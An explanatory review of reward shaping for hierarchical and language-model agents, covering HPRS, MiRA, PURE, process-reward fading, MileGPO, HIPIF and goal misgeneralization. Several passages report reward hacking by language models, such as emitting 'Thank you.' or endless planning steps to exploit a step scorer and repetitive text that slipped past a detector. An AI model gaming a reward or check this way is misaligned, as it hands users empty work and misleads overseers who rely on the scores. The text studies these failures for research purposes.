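The Rescue World state includes a map of the remaining supplies, and the example map in the prompts starts with two of each type. After the first delivery, fewer supplies remain of the type the agent has just delivered. A flat reward that penalises picking up the more plentiful type while both types remain therefore makes only the two acceptable orders optimal. The ambiguous state from the proof, with one supply of each type left, is possible, but an agent that follows the wish never reaches it.

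In iTHOR, an agent that alternates reaches the ambiguous state after placing one apple and one egg. No flat reward on that state can allow both alternating orders and nothing else, but one can require the order apple, egg, apple, egg, which always satisfies the wish. The failure of the hand-written flat rewards therefore doesn't show that flat rewards in general must fail.

The wish about the stool better illustrates a specification that depends on the current option, because an agent with empty hands may be heading for an egg or an apple. Even so, the hand-written flat reward got a perfect score on this wish by making the agent always avoid the stool. The score did not penalise unnecessary caution, so it could not distinguish an agent that followed the wish from one that followed a stricter rule.

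GPT-4o's flat rewards had more basic errors. In one example from Rescue World, the code stores the last delivered type as −1, with a comment that the real value should come from context. No supply has that number, so the agent can never earn the bonus. In an iTHOR example, the code treats the last item placed as an apple once any apple is in the sink. Agents with no reward for the wishes followed the Rescue World order perfectly in 20% of runs, compared with 12.5% for agents with flat rewards.

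### Why Kitchen matters most

Kitchen avoids most of these problems. It involves only one wish, which GPT-4o received in the same words for both kinds of reward. The state also shows which ingredients the agent has chopped, so a flat reward can express the wish. With hand-written rewards, flat or hierarchical, all agents followed the chopping order. The gap between 93% and 10% therefore comes from how hard flat rewards were for GPT-4o to write, not from a limit on what they can express.

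A hierarchical reward for Kitchen needs only a few lines of code, such as a bonus of 0.5 if the last option was "chop tomato" and the next is "chop onion". A flat reward must compute from coordinates whether the agent's next movement will chop an onion. Qian and colleagues' example of a flat reward mistakenly swaps the horizontal and vertical coordinates, so when the agent moves up, the code checks the cell to its left.

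This is a practical advantage, since a reward that is easy to write is also easier to check. But the experiment doesn't show that the advantage requires two levels of reward. Only the hierarchical functions received the names of the previous and current subtasks. Nobody tested a flat function whose state included the name of the last completed subtask. That test would have separated the value of the two-level structure from the value of good labels. The prompts also told GPT-4o not to store information between calls, so it could not build such a record itself. A model that writes better code than GPT-4o would probably make fewer coordinate errors, and the gap in Kitchen might then be smaller.

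### Ratings by people

The automatic scores come from rewards that Qian and colleagues wrote themselves, so they also asked people to judge the agents. They recruited 40 participants online and kept the 30 who correctly answered questions about the wishes, 15 for Rescue World and 15 for Kitchen. Each participant read the wishes, watched four or six videos, half for each kind of reward, and rated each agent from 1 (least aligned) to 5 (most aligned). Participants did not know which reward had trained which agent.

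| Wish | Flat reward | Hierarchical reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: keep to one supply type | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue World: overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Kitchen: chopping order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

Ratings for avoiding danger zones were similar for flat and hierarchical rewards. This makes sense because the state includes whether the agent is carrying something, and a flat reward can use that information.

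The participants' ratings mostly support the automatic scores. For keeping to one supply type, 76.9% of agents with hierarchical rewards and 12.5% of those with flat rewards got full marks from every participant, the same shares as had perfect automatic scores. In Kitchen, 71.4% of agents with hierarchical rewards got full marks from every participant, while 92.9% had perfect automatic scores, so participants found fault with some agents that had perfect automatic scores.

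As in the main experiment, participants saw only agents that had completed the task. They also judged whether an agent followed a written instruction, not whether they would want it to behave that way. Someone who asks a robot to finish one supply type first may change their mind after watching it walk past urgent supplies of the other type.

### Rewards ordered by importance

Some specifications rank requirements by priority rather than by order in time. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car on a walled track. The car must never hit a wall (safety) and must complete a lap (the target). It should also meet five comfort requirements: stay near the centre, keep above a minimum speed, keep below a maximum speed, steer gently, and change its controls smoothly. Safety comes before the target, and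 the target before comfort.

Their method, HPRS, gives each requirement $\varphi$ a score $r(\varphi,s)$, from 0 for the worst violation to 1 if the state satisfies it. Safety scores are always 0 or 1. The method multiplies each score by the scores of all the more important requirements and adds up the results:

$$\Psi(s) = \sum_{\varphi}\Big(\prod_{\varphi' \prec \varphi} r(\varphi',s)\Big)\, r(\varphi,s),$$

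where $\varphi' \prec \varphi$ means that $\varphi'$ is more important than $\varphi$. If $S$ is the car's safety score, $T$ the fraction of the lap it has completed and $C$ the sum of its five comfort scores, this becomes

$$\Psi = S + ST + STC.$$

A car that is halfway round the lap and fully comfortable has a value of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 4. If it hits a wall, $S$ is 0 and the value drops to 0. Comfort counts for almost nothing at the start of the lap and for more as the car progresses. The ranking is not strict, however. A car that has completed 90% of the lap with a comfort total of 1 has a value of 2.8, less than the comfortable car at the halfway point, although the target is supposed to outrank comfort.

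Berducci and colleagues use $\Psi$ for potential-based shaping, which adds the change in a score of the state to an existing reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \Psi(s') - \Psi(s).$$

The existing reward $R$ is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. The best policy for $R'$ is provably also best for $R$, but this guarantee is limited because $R$ ignores comfort and accounts for safety only in that a crash ends the episode before the car can finish. Under $R$, a car that finishes half its laps and crashes in the other half scores higher than one that finishes 49% and never crashes. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) offers a variant that makes safety a hard constraint and uses the shaped reward only for the target and comfort.

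If shaping can't change the best policy, it is puzzling that comfort requirements should affect a fully trained agent at all. Part of the answer is the discount factor. The proof assumes no discounting, but *HPRS*, a later journal article on the method, lists a discount factor of 0.99 for training. With the shaping term above, the total over $n$ steps is then

$$-\Psi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\gamma^{t-1}\,\Psi(s_t) + \gamma^{n-1}\,\Psi(s_n).$$

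The middle term doesn't cancel, so the agent effectively earns 1% of $\Psi$ at every step and gains from staying safe and comfortable along the way. The guarantee no longer applies, though the designer may well want this behaviour.

### Tests of HPRS

*HPRS* compares the method with other rewards on eight simulated tasks. One alternative is the reward that experts had written for each environment, and another adds up the scores for all the requirements with equal weights. For each task and reward, the evaluation covered 500 episodes. On five of the tasks, the shares of episodes in which the agent reached its target without breaking a safety requirement were:

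| Task | Expert-written reward | Equal weights | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart and pass an obstacle | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| Walk on two legs over rough ground | 29% | 3% | 85% |
| Drive a lap | 74% | 69% | 73% |
| Follow another car | 97% | 73% | 99% |
| Walk to a goal as a humanoid robot | 99% | 0% | 74% |

Equal weights were good enough for the pole task but failed on both walking tasks in the table. Lowering the weights for less important requirements, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, did not help on the walking tasks. This is good evidence that multiplying the scores works better than fixed weights on difficult tasks, at least for the weights tested.

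The comparison with expert-written rewards is less one-sided. On the humanoid task, HPRS scored 28% against 23% on a combined measure that also counts comfort, but its rate of reaching the goal was 25 percentage points lower. Because HPRS ranks reaching the goal above comfort, the expert-written reward did better by HPRS's own priorities.

The researchers trained agents with and without the comfort requirements to measure their effect. In the lap task, adding them raised the share of time with gentle steering from 8% to 27% and with smooth control from 32% to 70%. Time below the maximum speed rose from 36% to 99%, but time above the minimum speed fell from 89% to 48%. Comfort requirements can conflict with each other, and HPRS has no rule for resolving these conflicts because all comfort requirements have the same rank.

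*HPRS* also reports that agents give up comfort when it conflicts with safety or the target. The pole task tests this most directly, because the agent has to tip the pole to get under the obstacle, which breaks the comfort requirement to keep the pole balanced. Agents trained with HPRS still reached the target safely in 87% of episodes. The track's tight turns could also explain the low figure for gentle steering. But the ablation removed all the comfort requirements at once and measured only comfort, so it doesn't show how many laps or safe episodes the agents lost by trying to meet them.

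The last test used real F1TENTH cars, which are a tenth of full size. The researchers trained the driving policy in simulation on two tracks, 21 and 52 metres long, and varied the steering, speed and sensor noise to help it cope with differences between the simulator and the real car. They then ran it on a physical copy of the shorter track, and the car completed a full lap. A second policy followed a leading car on a 13.5-metre track. The researchers did not report success rates or test policies trained with other rewards on the same tracks. The demonstrations show that a policy trained with HPRS can work on real hardware, but not how much the ordering of the requirements contributed.

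## Training experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent starts with what it has learned from a large body of text, whereas most of the agents described so far started with no knowledge. It acts by writing more text, such as a command to click a button on a web page, rather than by controlling a robot or a game character. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model in the usual terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward is usually zero until the model has finished. The final reward may depend on whether the answer is correct, whether a program passes its tests, or how another model rates the result.

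A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward $o_i$ with those of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{o_i - \text{mean}(o)}{\text{standard deviation}(o)}.$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5. This method has two problems on long tasks. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If an attempt succeeds despite several mistakes, training reinforces the mistakes too.

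Milestone and process rewards can help with both problems. A failed attempt that reached the right page can receive a higher reward than one that never left the home page, and the model can be rewarded for its third step and penalised for its seventh. These rewards may also discourage a model from guessing an answer and making up the reasoning, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns can happen when only correct final answers are rewarded. Reliable scores for the steps are hard to get. Yang and colleagues note that people labelled every step in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solutions, and that cheaper automatic labels are often worse.

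### Rewards for progress on websites

In March 2026, Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested milestone rewards in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They used WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on realistic websites, including a forum, a shop, a map and a code-sharing site. They first sorted the failures of existing agents by cause. The most common was getting stuck partway through a task and repeating the same few actions. Their training method, MiRA, therefore rewards progress through the middle of a task.

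A large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the task and a screenshot of the first page and writes a list of sub-goals, typically four. If the task is to find the grand total of an invoice, the sub-goals are to go to the invoices section, search for the invoice, open it and find the total. After each of the agent's steps, the same model checks which sub-goals the agent has completed.

A program turns these decisions into a progress label between 0 and 1 for every step of a successful run. If the agent completes sub-goal $j$ at step $t_j$ and the next one at step $t_{j+1}$, the label in between rises in a straight line:

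$$p_t = \frac{1}{K}\left(j + \frac{t - t_j}{t_{j+1} - t_j}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of sub-goals. Suppose the agent completes the first three invoice sub-goals at steps 2, 3 and 7 and finishes at step 10. The labels are 0.25 at step 2, 0.5 at step 3, 0.625 at step 5, 0.75 at step 7 and 1 at step 10. The last stretch always extends to the end of the run, even if the checker ticks off the final sub-goal earlier, so that closing steps such as submitting the answer also count as progress.

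Wang and colleagues then trained a second language model, the progress critic, to predict these labels from the task, the actions so far and the current page. Its prediction $P(s)$ supplies the extra reward during training:

$$r' = r + \alpha\,[P(s') - P(s)].$$

The final reward $r$ is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The agent gains 0.075 when a step raises predicted progress from 0.25 to 0.5, and loses the same amount if the prediction falls back to 0.25.

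All the agents below use the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Supervised tuning trains an agent to imitate example runs, and WebRL is an earlier reinforcement learning method that rewards only final success.

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 without further training | 6.4% |
| After supervised tuning | 30.9% |
| After supervised tuning and WebRL | 35.1% |
| After supervised tuning and MiRA without the progress critic | about 35% |
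| After supervised tuning and full MiRA | 43.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because those agents differ only in the progress reward. The gap of about 8 percentage points corresponds to 13 of the 165 tasks. It remained when each agent had eight attempts per task, so the reward did more than make the agent consistent on tasks it could already do. The rule for updating the policy mattered at least as much. When Wang and colleagues changed this rule but kept the progress reward, the agent reached only about 33%, less than it did without the progress reward.

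In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check its progress against a list of sub-goals while it worked, without any training. Its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, about as large a gain as Gemma got from the progress reward. An agent can therefore benefit from a good list of sub-goals even if it is not rewarded for completing them.

These figures are useful only for comparing training methods on the same model. They don't apply to current web agents, which use much stronger models.

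The trained agent also failed differently. It got stuck in about 21% of runs, down from 33% after supervised tuning, but stopped with a wrong result in about 31%, more often than before. Wang and colleagues saw this increase in wrong results in all their trained agents. They attribute it to the large reward for stopping successfully and to an automatic judge that often checked whether the agent had reached the right page but not whether its answer was right.

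Completing the sub-goals was a useful but imperfect sign of success. In a validation set, about one in five runs that completed every sub-goal still failed the task, and about 40% of successful runs skipped at least one sub-goal.

### Why the shaping theorem only partly applies

MiRA's extra reward resembles potential-based shaping but breaks two of the theorem's conditions. Wang and colleagues leave the discount factor $\gamma$ out of this reward, although they train with $\gamma$ at 0.9, and their algorithm has no step that sets the potential to zero at the end of a run. An agent can therefore keep its reward for progress on a task it never finishes.

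Suppose one run completes three of four sub-goals in three steps and then gives up, while another progresses evenly and succeeds on step 20. Their discounted returns would be:

| | Gives up after three sub-goals | Succeeds on step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| MiRA's formula, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| MiRA's formula, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Shaping that meets the theorem's conditions | 0 | 0.14 |

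With the smaller weight, success still pays better. With the larger one, the agent does better by giving up.

The results fit this concern. On validation tasks, the success rate was 30.9% with no progress reward, 36.4% with $\alpha$ at 0.3, 28.5% at 0.5 and 25.5% at 0.8. This shows that too large a progress reward can be worse than none. It doesn't prove that the best policy changed, since even a correct potential can misdirect the training of a network that is still learning.

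The critic also keeps learning during training, so the potential changes. This matters less, because the guarantee can cover changing potentials. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their practical version of shaping gives up the strict guarantee. They suggest fading out the progress reward during training so that the final policy depends on the task reward alone. They also point out that the progress reward can't help an agent that never reaches the first sub-goal.

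### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

MiRA rewards the change in progress from one step to the next. Many process rewards score each step's quality separately, so the designer has to decide how to combine the scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied this choice on mathematics problems. They used PRM800K to train a process reward model that gives correct steps high scores and incorrect steps low or negative scores, then used those scores to train other models.

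The usual approach credits each step with its return, the discounted sum of all the scores from that step on. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead. If $r_t$ is the score for step $t$ and step $w$ is the worst in the solution, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

The idea comes from a common use of process reward models after training, in which a program picks, from many candidate solutions, the one whose weakest step scores highest. The program compares the weakest steps because one wrong step can invalidate a proof, however good the others are.

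Here is an invented solution in four steps, with $\gamma = 1$:

| Step | Score | Credit using the sum | Credit using the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the solution | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 2. List what the problem gives | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 3. Calculate, with an error | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 4. State a wrong answer | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The sum rewards the planning step in a wrong solution and discourages the attempt to calculate. A model that stopped after step 2 would get even more credit for its first step, 1.4, and every further planning step would add to the total. With the minimum, extra planning can't raise the credit, and the model becomes less likely to repeat any step up to and including the error.

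PURE doesn't need new training code for this. It multiplies each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores,

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i,$$

and then adds up the results as usual. With $T = 0.1$, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the third step in the example gets 98% of the weight. The first three steps each end up with a credit of about −0.49 and the fourth with almost zero.

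With the ordinary sum, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after 25 updates. After 80 updates, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. With process rewards, the model also needed only about 30% as many updates to reach a given accuracy on one benchmark as with rewards for correct final answers alone.

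The final scores differ less. The model averaged 48.3 when trained on correct answers alone. Cheng and colleagues report 49.3 for process rewards alone, although the five scores they list average 48.3. When they combined process rewards with correct answers for a tenth of the problems, the average rose to 53.3. Nearly all of that gain came from one small benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four, all three versions averaged between 45 and 46. The combination also did best with two other models, by two to three points. It probably helps, but by less than the 53.3 average suggests.

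### Three ways to cheat a step scorer

Cheng and colleagues observed three kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the model wrote thinking steps but never solved the problem, as we would expect from the four-step example. This happened when they summed the rewards, and taking the minimum instead prevented it.

In the second, the model wrote its whole solution as one very long step. This happened because one version of the algorithm subtracted an average step score at every step, so of two solutions with the same total score, the one with more steps lost more. A single step also leaves the process reward model no separate steps to check. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by computing the average over a fixed number of tokens, so that the number of steps no longer mattered.

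In the third and most extreme case, the model gave irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text so far, with no information about whether more will follow, so it gave these replies high scores. Taking the minimum step score doesn't help, because a harmless reply has no bad step. In the four-step example, stopping after step 2 gives a minimum of 0.6, while attempting the calculation and getting it wrong gives −0.5.

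This third kind of hacking appeared in every experiment that used process rewards alone. In the main experiment, it began after about 270 updates, when the process reward rose and the share of correct answers fell sharply. The benchmark scores above come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect this decline. Supplying correct answers for a tenth of the problems reduced the hacking, since a model that outputs only "Thank you." never gets the reward for a correct answer.

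Even that remedy failed in a test that doubled the process rewards. The model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the correct answer, so the answer checker accepted them. Training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the reward for repetitive solutions, but the model produced kinds of repetition that their detector missed.

### Fading the process reward out

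Mathematics problems are short compared with the work people now give agents. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (October 2026) compared rewards on tasks of different lengths. They used 49 films and their trailers, and divided trailer editing into four types of task: choosing shots, putting shots in order, trimming them to length, and adding sound and transitions before rendering the result. Before training, the first three types took the agent 15 to 22 turns on average, and the fourth took 87.

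They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 tasks for 50 updates and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films. One version used GRPO with a reward for the finished work only. Two others also had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, score every turn. For turn $t$ of attempt $i$, the combined advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\, A_{i,t}^{\text{process}},$$

where the second term compares the turn's score with the scores of the other attempts at the same turn number. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. In one version it stayed there, and in the other it fell to zero between updates 20 and 30. The scores on the test tasks, from 0 to 1, were:

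| | Choose shots | Order shots | Trim shots | Sound and transitions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Process reward, fading to zero | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

On the three shorter tasks, the outcome reward was enough, and the process reward added little even when it faded out. With a fixed weight, it hurt performance. In the shot-selection task, the agent trained with the fixed weight did worse than before training and barely better than the 0.478 an agent would score by selecting every shot. On the longest task, the process reward helped even with a fixed weight, and it nearly tripled the gain from training when it faded out.

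When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the scores for finished work fell. The agent made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 for the agent with only an outcome reward, and looked at more frames of film. It ran out of its allowance before finishing in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 6.2% when the process reward faded out and 0.3% with the outcome reward alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the process reward at first helped the agent learn useful habits, such as looking at the footage before cutting it, but later led it to overdo them.

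The formula compares each turn only with other attempts at the same point, so an agent can earn good scores on every turn without ever delivering anything. Inspecting one more frame may look sensible at turn 30 and again at turn 31, while handing in an unpolished result may look careless.

Process rewards helped on the longest task, plausibly because its attempts mixed good and bad turns more evenly than attempts at the shorter tasks. An outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so it is least informative when the turns are most mixed. Zhao and colleagues had their process judge label every turn by the untrained agent as good, neutral or bad, and scored the mix in each attempt from 0 (all non-neutral turns were of one kind) to 1 (an equal split). The shorter tasks scored between 0.30 and 0.39, and the longest scored 0.65. However, no experiment varied the mixing while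 keeping the length the same.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests four times but report only one trained model per method, and only 26 test tasks were of the longest type. They chose when to fade the reward out after seeing where the fixed version went wrong, which a designer with a new task could not do in advance. The score for sound and transitions comes from two language-model judgments, with no fixed check. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the finished work and a different model from the same family judged the turns, so the two may share some preferences.

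More detailed feedback was not always better. In another version, a frozen copy of the model, given the reference answers, supplied a target for every token. The overall score was 0.277, about the same as without training. When the copy was given suggestions for each turn instead, the score fell to 0.044.

### Scoring steps without a judge

A designer can avoid a judge model by working out the milestones from the results. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier method called GraphGPO, which merges all the attempts at a task into a map of the states they visited. GraphGPO gives an action more credit if it leads to a state fewer steps from success. This often produces ties. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, 73% of pairs of actions available in the same state got equal credit early in training.

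MileGPO breaks some of these ties by finding milestones and traps. Suppose four of eight attempts at a household task succeed, and five of the eight reach a state where the agent holds a clean mug. If four of those five succeed, the success rate through that state is 80%, compared with 50% overall, which counts in favour of making it a milestone. States also score higher when many successful attempts visit them. A trap is a state that keeps recurring in failed attempts and never appears in successful ones.

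Each state has a potential $\Phi$ that is higher the closer it is to a strong milestone, and an action earns

$$\delta^{+} = \max\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),\ 0\big).$$

A matching term subtracts credit for moving towards traps. The maximum removes the negative half of potential-based shaping, so the agent gains reward for approaching a milestone but loses none for moving away. Qian, Wu and colleagues state that this rule doesn't preserve the best policy. An agent that could add up these rewards would gain by moving back and forth, like the agent that rode its bicycle in circles around the starting point. MileGPO limits this risk by using the score only to compare actions from the same state, alongside the credit for getting closer to success.

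They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and measured its success rate in WebShop and on unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator.

| Method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, without milestones | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Milestones and traps with equal weights | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Weighted by how reliably they predict the result | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Full MileGPO, which also checks for local progress | 94.6% | 78.6% |

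Unweighted milestones performed slightly worse than no milestones. A state can lie on many successful paths without helping, just as every delivery by the courier robot passes through the corridor outside its charging dock. The last refinement measures whether entering a state brings the agent closer to success, and whether it works better than the other actions tried from the same place. The advantage in WebShop is less certain than it appears in the table, because the GraphGPO figure comes from a rerun by Qian, Wu and colleagues, while GraphGPO's developers originally reported 78.7%. The method also needs some successful attempts before it can find any milestones.

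Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, pay nothing for good steps and only penalise clear mistakes. Their agent is the closest of these to a hierarchical policy. A single model writes its own sub-goal, acts until it judges the sub-goal complete, replaces the details of that stage with a short record, and writes the next sub-goal. Simple rules subtract reward in four cases:

- The sub-goal mentions an object that isn't in the environment.
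- The run succeeds, but one of its sub-goals ended with a message such as "Nothing happens".
- The agent repeats an action under the same sub-goal and gets the same response.
- The output doesn't have the required format.

The agent can't build up reward by completing easy sub-goals, because the best it can do is avoid every penalty. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the penalties raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 90.3% to 96.1% and added 5 to 8 percentage points on two other benchmarks. They also shortened the average ALFWorld run from 20.7 steps to 16.5, whereas the fixed process reward in the video-editing experiment made runs longer.

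The rest of the design contributed more, since success on ALFWorld fell to 73.9% without sub-goals and short records. Penalties can also be unfair. The third rule would penalize an agent that has to repeat an action and sees the same screen several times while waiting for a slow web page.

### Why the results differ

Task length explains part of the disagreement. In video editing, process rewards made a large difference only on the task that took more than 60 turns even after training. But they also helped on ALFWorld and WebArena-Lite, where successful runs are often shorter than 20 steps. The form of the outcome reward may explain this. ALFWorld and WebArena-Lite give a reward of 1 or 0, so an attempt that almost succeeds earns the same as one that fails completely. Of the three shorter editing tasks, two give partial credit for each correctly chosen or ordered shot, and the third scores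 how closely the cuts match, so the outcome reward already distinguishes better attempts from worse ones.

An agent's behaviour also depends on whether it can collect a reward repeatedly. MiRA's progress reward can add up to at most 0.3 over a run, however long the agent wanders. Summed step scores have no such limit, so a model can keep adding planning steps, just as the boat in CoastRunners could keep hitting targets. HIPIF's penalties can't add anything to the reward for success. Rewarding differences in progress is safer than rewarding each good step, but MiRA's results with larger weights show that it isn't enough if the agent can keep the reward after giving up.

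The third difference is how each method judges the agent's steps. HIPIF relies on messages from the environment, which are hard to exploit but reveal only obvious errors. MileGPO relies on final results, which are scarce on difficult tasks. MiRA uses a language model to check narrow questions, such as whether the agent has opened the invoice, but still depends on the model answering them correctly. The judge in the video-editing experiment had to decide whether a turn was good, which makes it much easier for a turn that looks good but achieves nothing to pass.

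Nobody has compared these judges on the same task with the same model. Two of the experiments kept the same judge and changed one other thing. Cheng and colleagues changed how they combined the step scores, and training that had collapsed then produced a usable model. Zhao and colleagues changed how long the process reward lasted, and the overall score rose from 0.334 to 0.447. A better judge may therefore not fix a failing process reward, because the judge may not be the cause.

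## Tests in environments where sub-goal and task come apart

Suppose every building in the courier robot's training has a locked door, and the key is the only way to open it. Two policies earn the same return there. One aims for the delivery and fetches the key because the door is locked. The other fetches the key whether or not the door is locked, and then delivers the parcel. Both choose the same action at every step of every training episode, so neither a high training score nor a test in a thousand more buildings with locked doors can show which policy the robot learned.

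Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that when two settings of a policy network's weights do equally well in training, which one the agent learns depends on the tendencies built into the network and the learning algorithm, and on chance, such as the network's random starting weights.

The two policies behave differently when the door is open. Suppose the desk is 40 steps away if the robot goes straight through the doorway, and 60 if it fetches the key first, reaching the key on step 20. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns 0.67 and the detour earns 0.55.

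### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a compact definition of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal. Let $R$ be the intended reward, $R'$ some other reward, and $\pi_R$ and $\pi_{R'}$ the policies that maximise them. An agent with policy $\pi$ misgeneralizes if some $R'$ exists for which

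$$\pi \approx \pi_{R'} \approx \pi_R \ \text{ in the training environments}, \qquad \pi \approx \pi_{R'} \not\approx \pi_R \ \text{ in the test environments}.$$

For the courier, $R$ could pay for any delivery and $R'$ only for a delivery made with the key in hand. Two other faults can look similar:

| Fault | What the robot does at an open door | Return under the reward that trained it |
|---|---|---|
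| Loss of skill | Gets stuck in the doorway or wanders about | Low |
| Goal misgeneralization | Walks efficiently to the key, then delivers | Lower than it could be |
| Wrongly specified reward | Walks efficiently to the key, then delivers | As high as possible |

The last two differ only in what the designer rewarded. With a one-time bonus of 0.2 for the key, the detour earns 0.55 + 0.16 = 0.71, which beats 0.67 for the direct route. A robot that takes the detour is then maximizing its reward, and the reward is misspecified. With a bonus of 0.1, the detour earns only 0.63, so a robot that still takes it has misgeneralized. The two routes earn the same when the bonus is about 0.15. Under potential-based shaping, the direct route is always best, so the detour always counts as misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that misspecification and misgeneralization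 can also occur together.

Separating misgeneralization from loss of skill is harder. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare two explanations of an agent's path: that it seeks a goal, or that it follows a fixed rule for choosing a move based on what is in front of it. They average the path's probability over many possible goals, then over many possible rules, and see which average is higher. They tested this on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% chance of being goal-directed, while one that wandered until it met a memorised route had a 7% chance. The calculation quickly becomes too large for complex environments.

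Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new environment, meaning that a little more training or a better prompt would make it do the task well. This requirement is easier to check. A robot that fetches the key because it can't recognise an open doorway fails it, even if its behaviour looks purposeful.

### Keys, chests and shields

In one of the early demonstrations, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues adapted a maze game in which each key opens one chest and then disappears. Agents earned a reward for every chest they opened and nothing for picking up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the reward stayed the same.

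The trained agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys had no chest to open. Occasionally an agent headed for the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. It then spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them and left the remaining chests closed.

Getting stuck under the inventory lowers an agent's return much more than taking surplus keys does. The discount factor was 0.999, so a detour of 100 steps before the last chest lowers the value of that chest by only about 10%, while a stuck agent loses all of it. Langosco and colleagues report that the return was much lower in the mazes with many keys, but they don't count how often agents took surplus keys or got stuck.

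The keys carried no reward of their own, so an agent can come to pursue a sub-goal even under a flat reward, which has no sub-goal rewards. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learned to seek keys because they picked up keys more often than they opened chests, and because picking up a key reliably led to opening a chest in training. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers varied only the ratio of keys to chests, which does not test it.

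Shah and colleagues found something similar in a grid where agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each and lose 1 whenever a monster catches them. Agents can also pick up shields, which earn no reward. When a monster hits an agent that has a shield, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

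One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields. It shifted partly towards apples, but still gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had seen the grid without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. The grid and its rules were the same in training and testing. The 25-step agent reached an unfamiliar situation by destroying all the monsters, and a tester who stopped every episode at step 25 would never have seen it.

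A third case from Shah and colleagues involves no reward training. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten examples in which it had to ask a user for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it responded with "What's 6?" before answering. A question had come before every correct answer in the examples, and the model continued this pattern even though 6 + 2 has no unknowns.

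Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples show that it can happen but not how often.

### How much training has to separate the goals

A designer who suspects the problem can add some buildings with open doors to the training, but a few of them barely affect the average return. If 1% of buildings have open doors, the needless trip to the key lowers the return by 0.12 in those buildings and the overall average by about 0.001. Training stops well before it can reliably remove an error that small.

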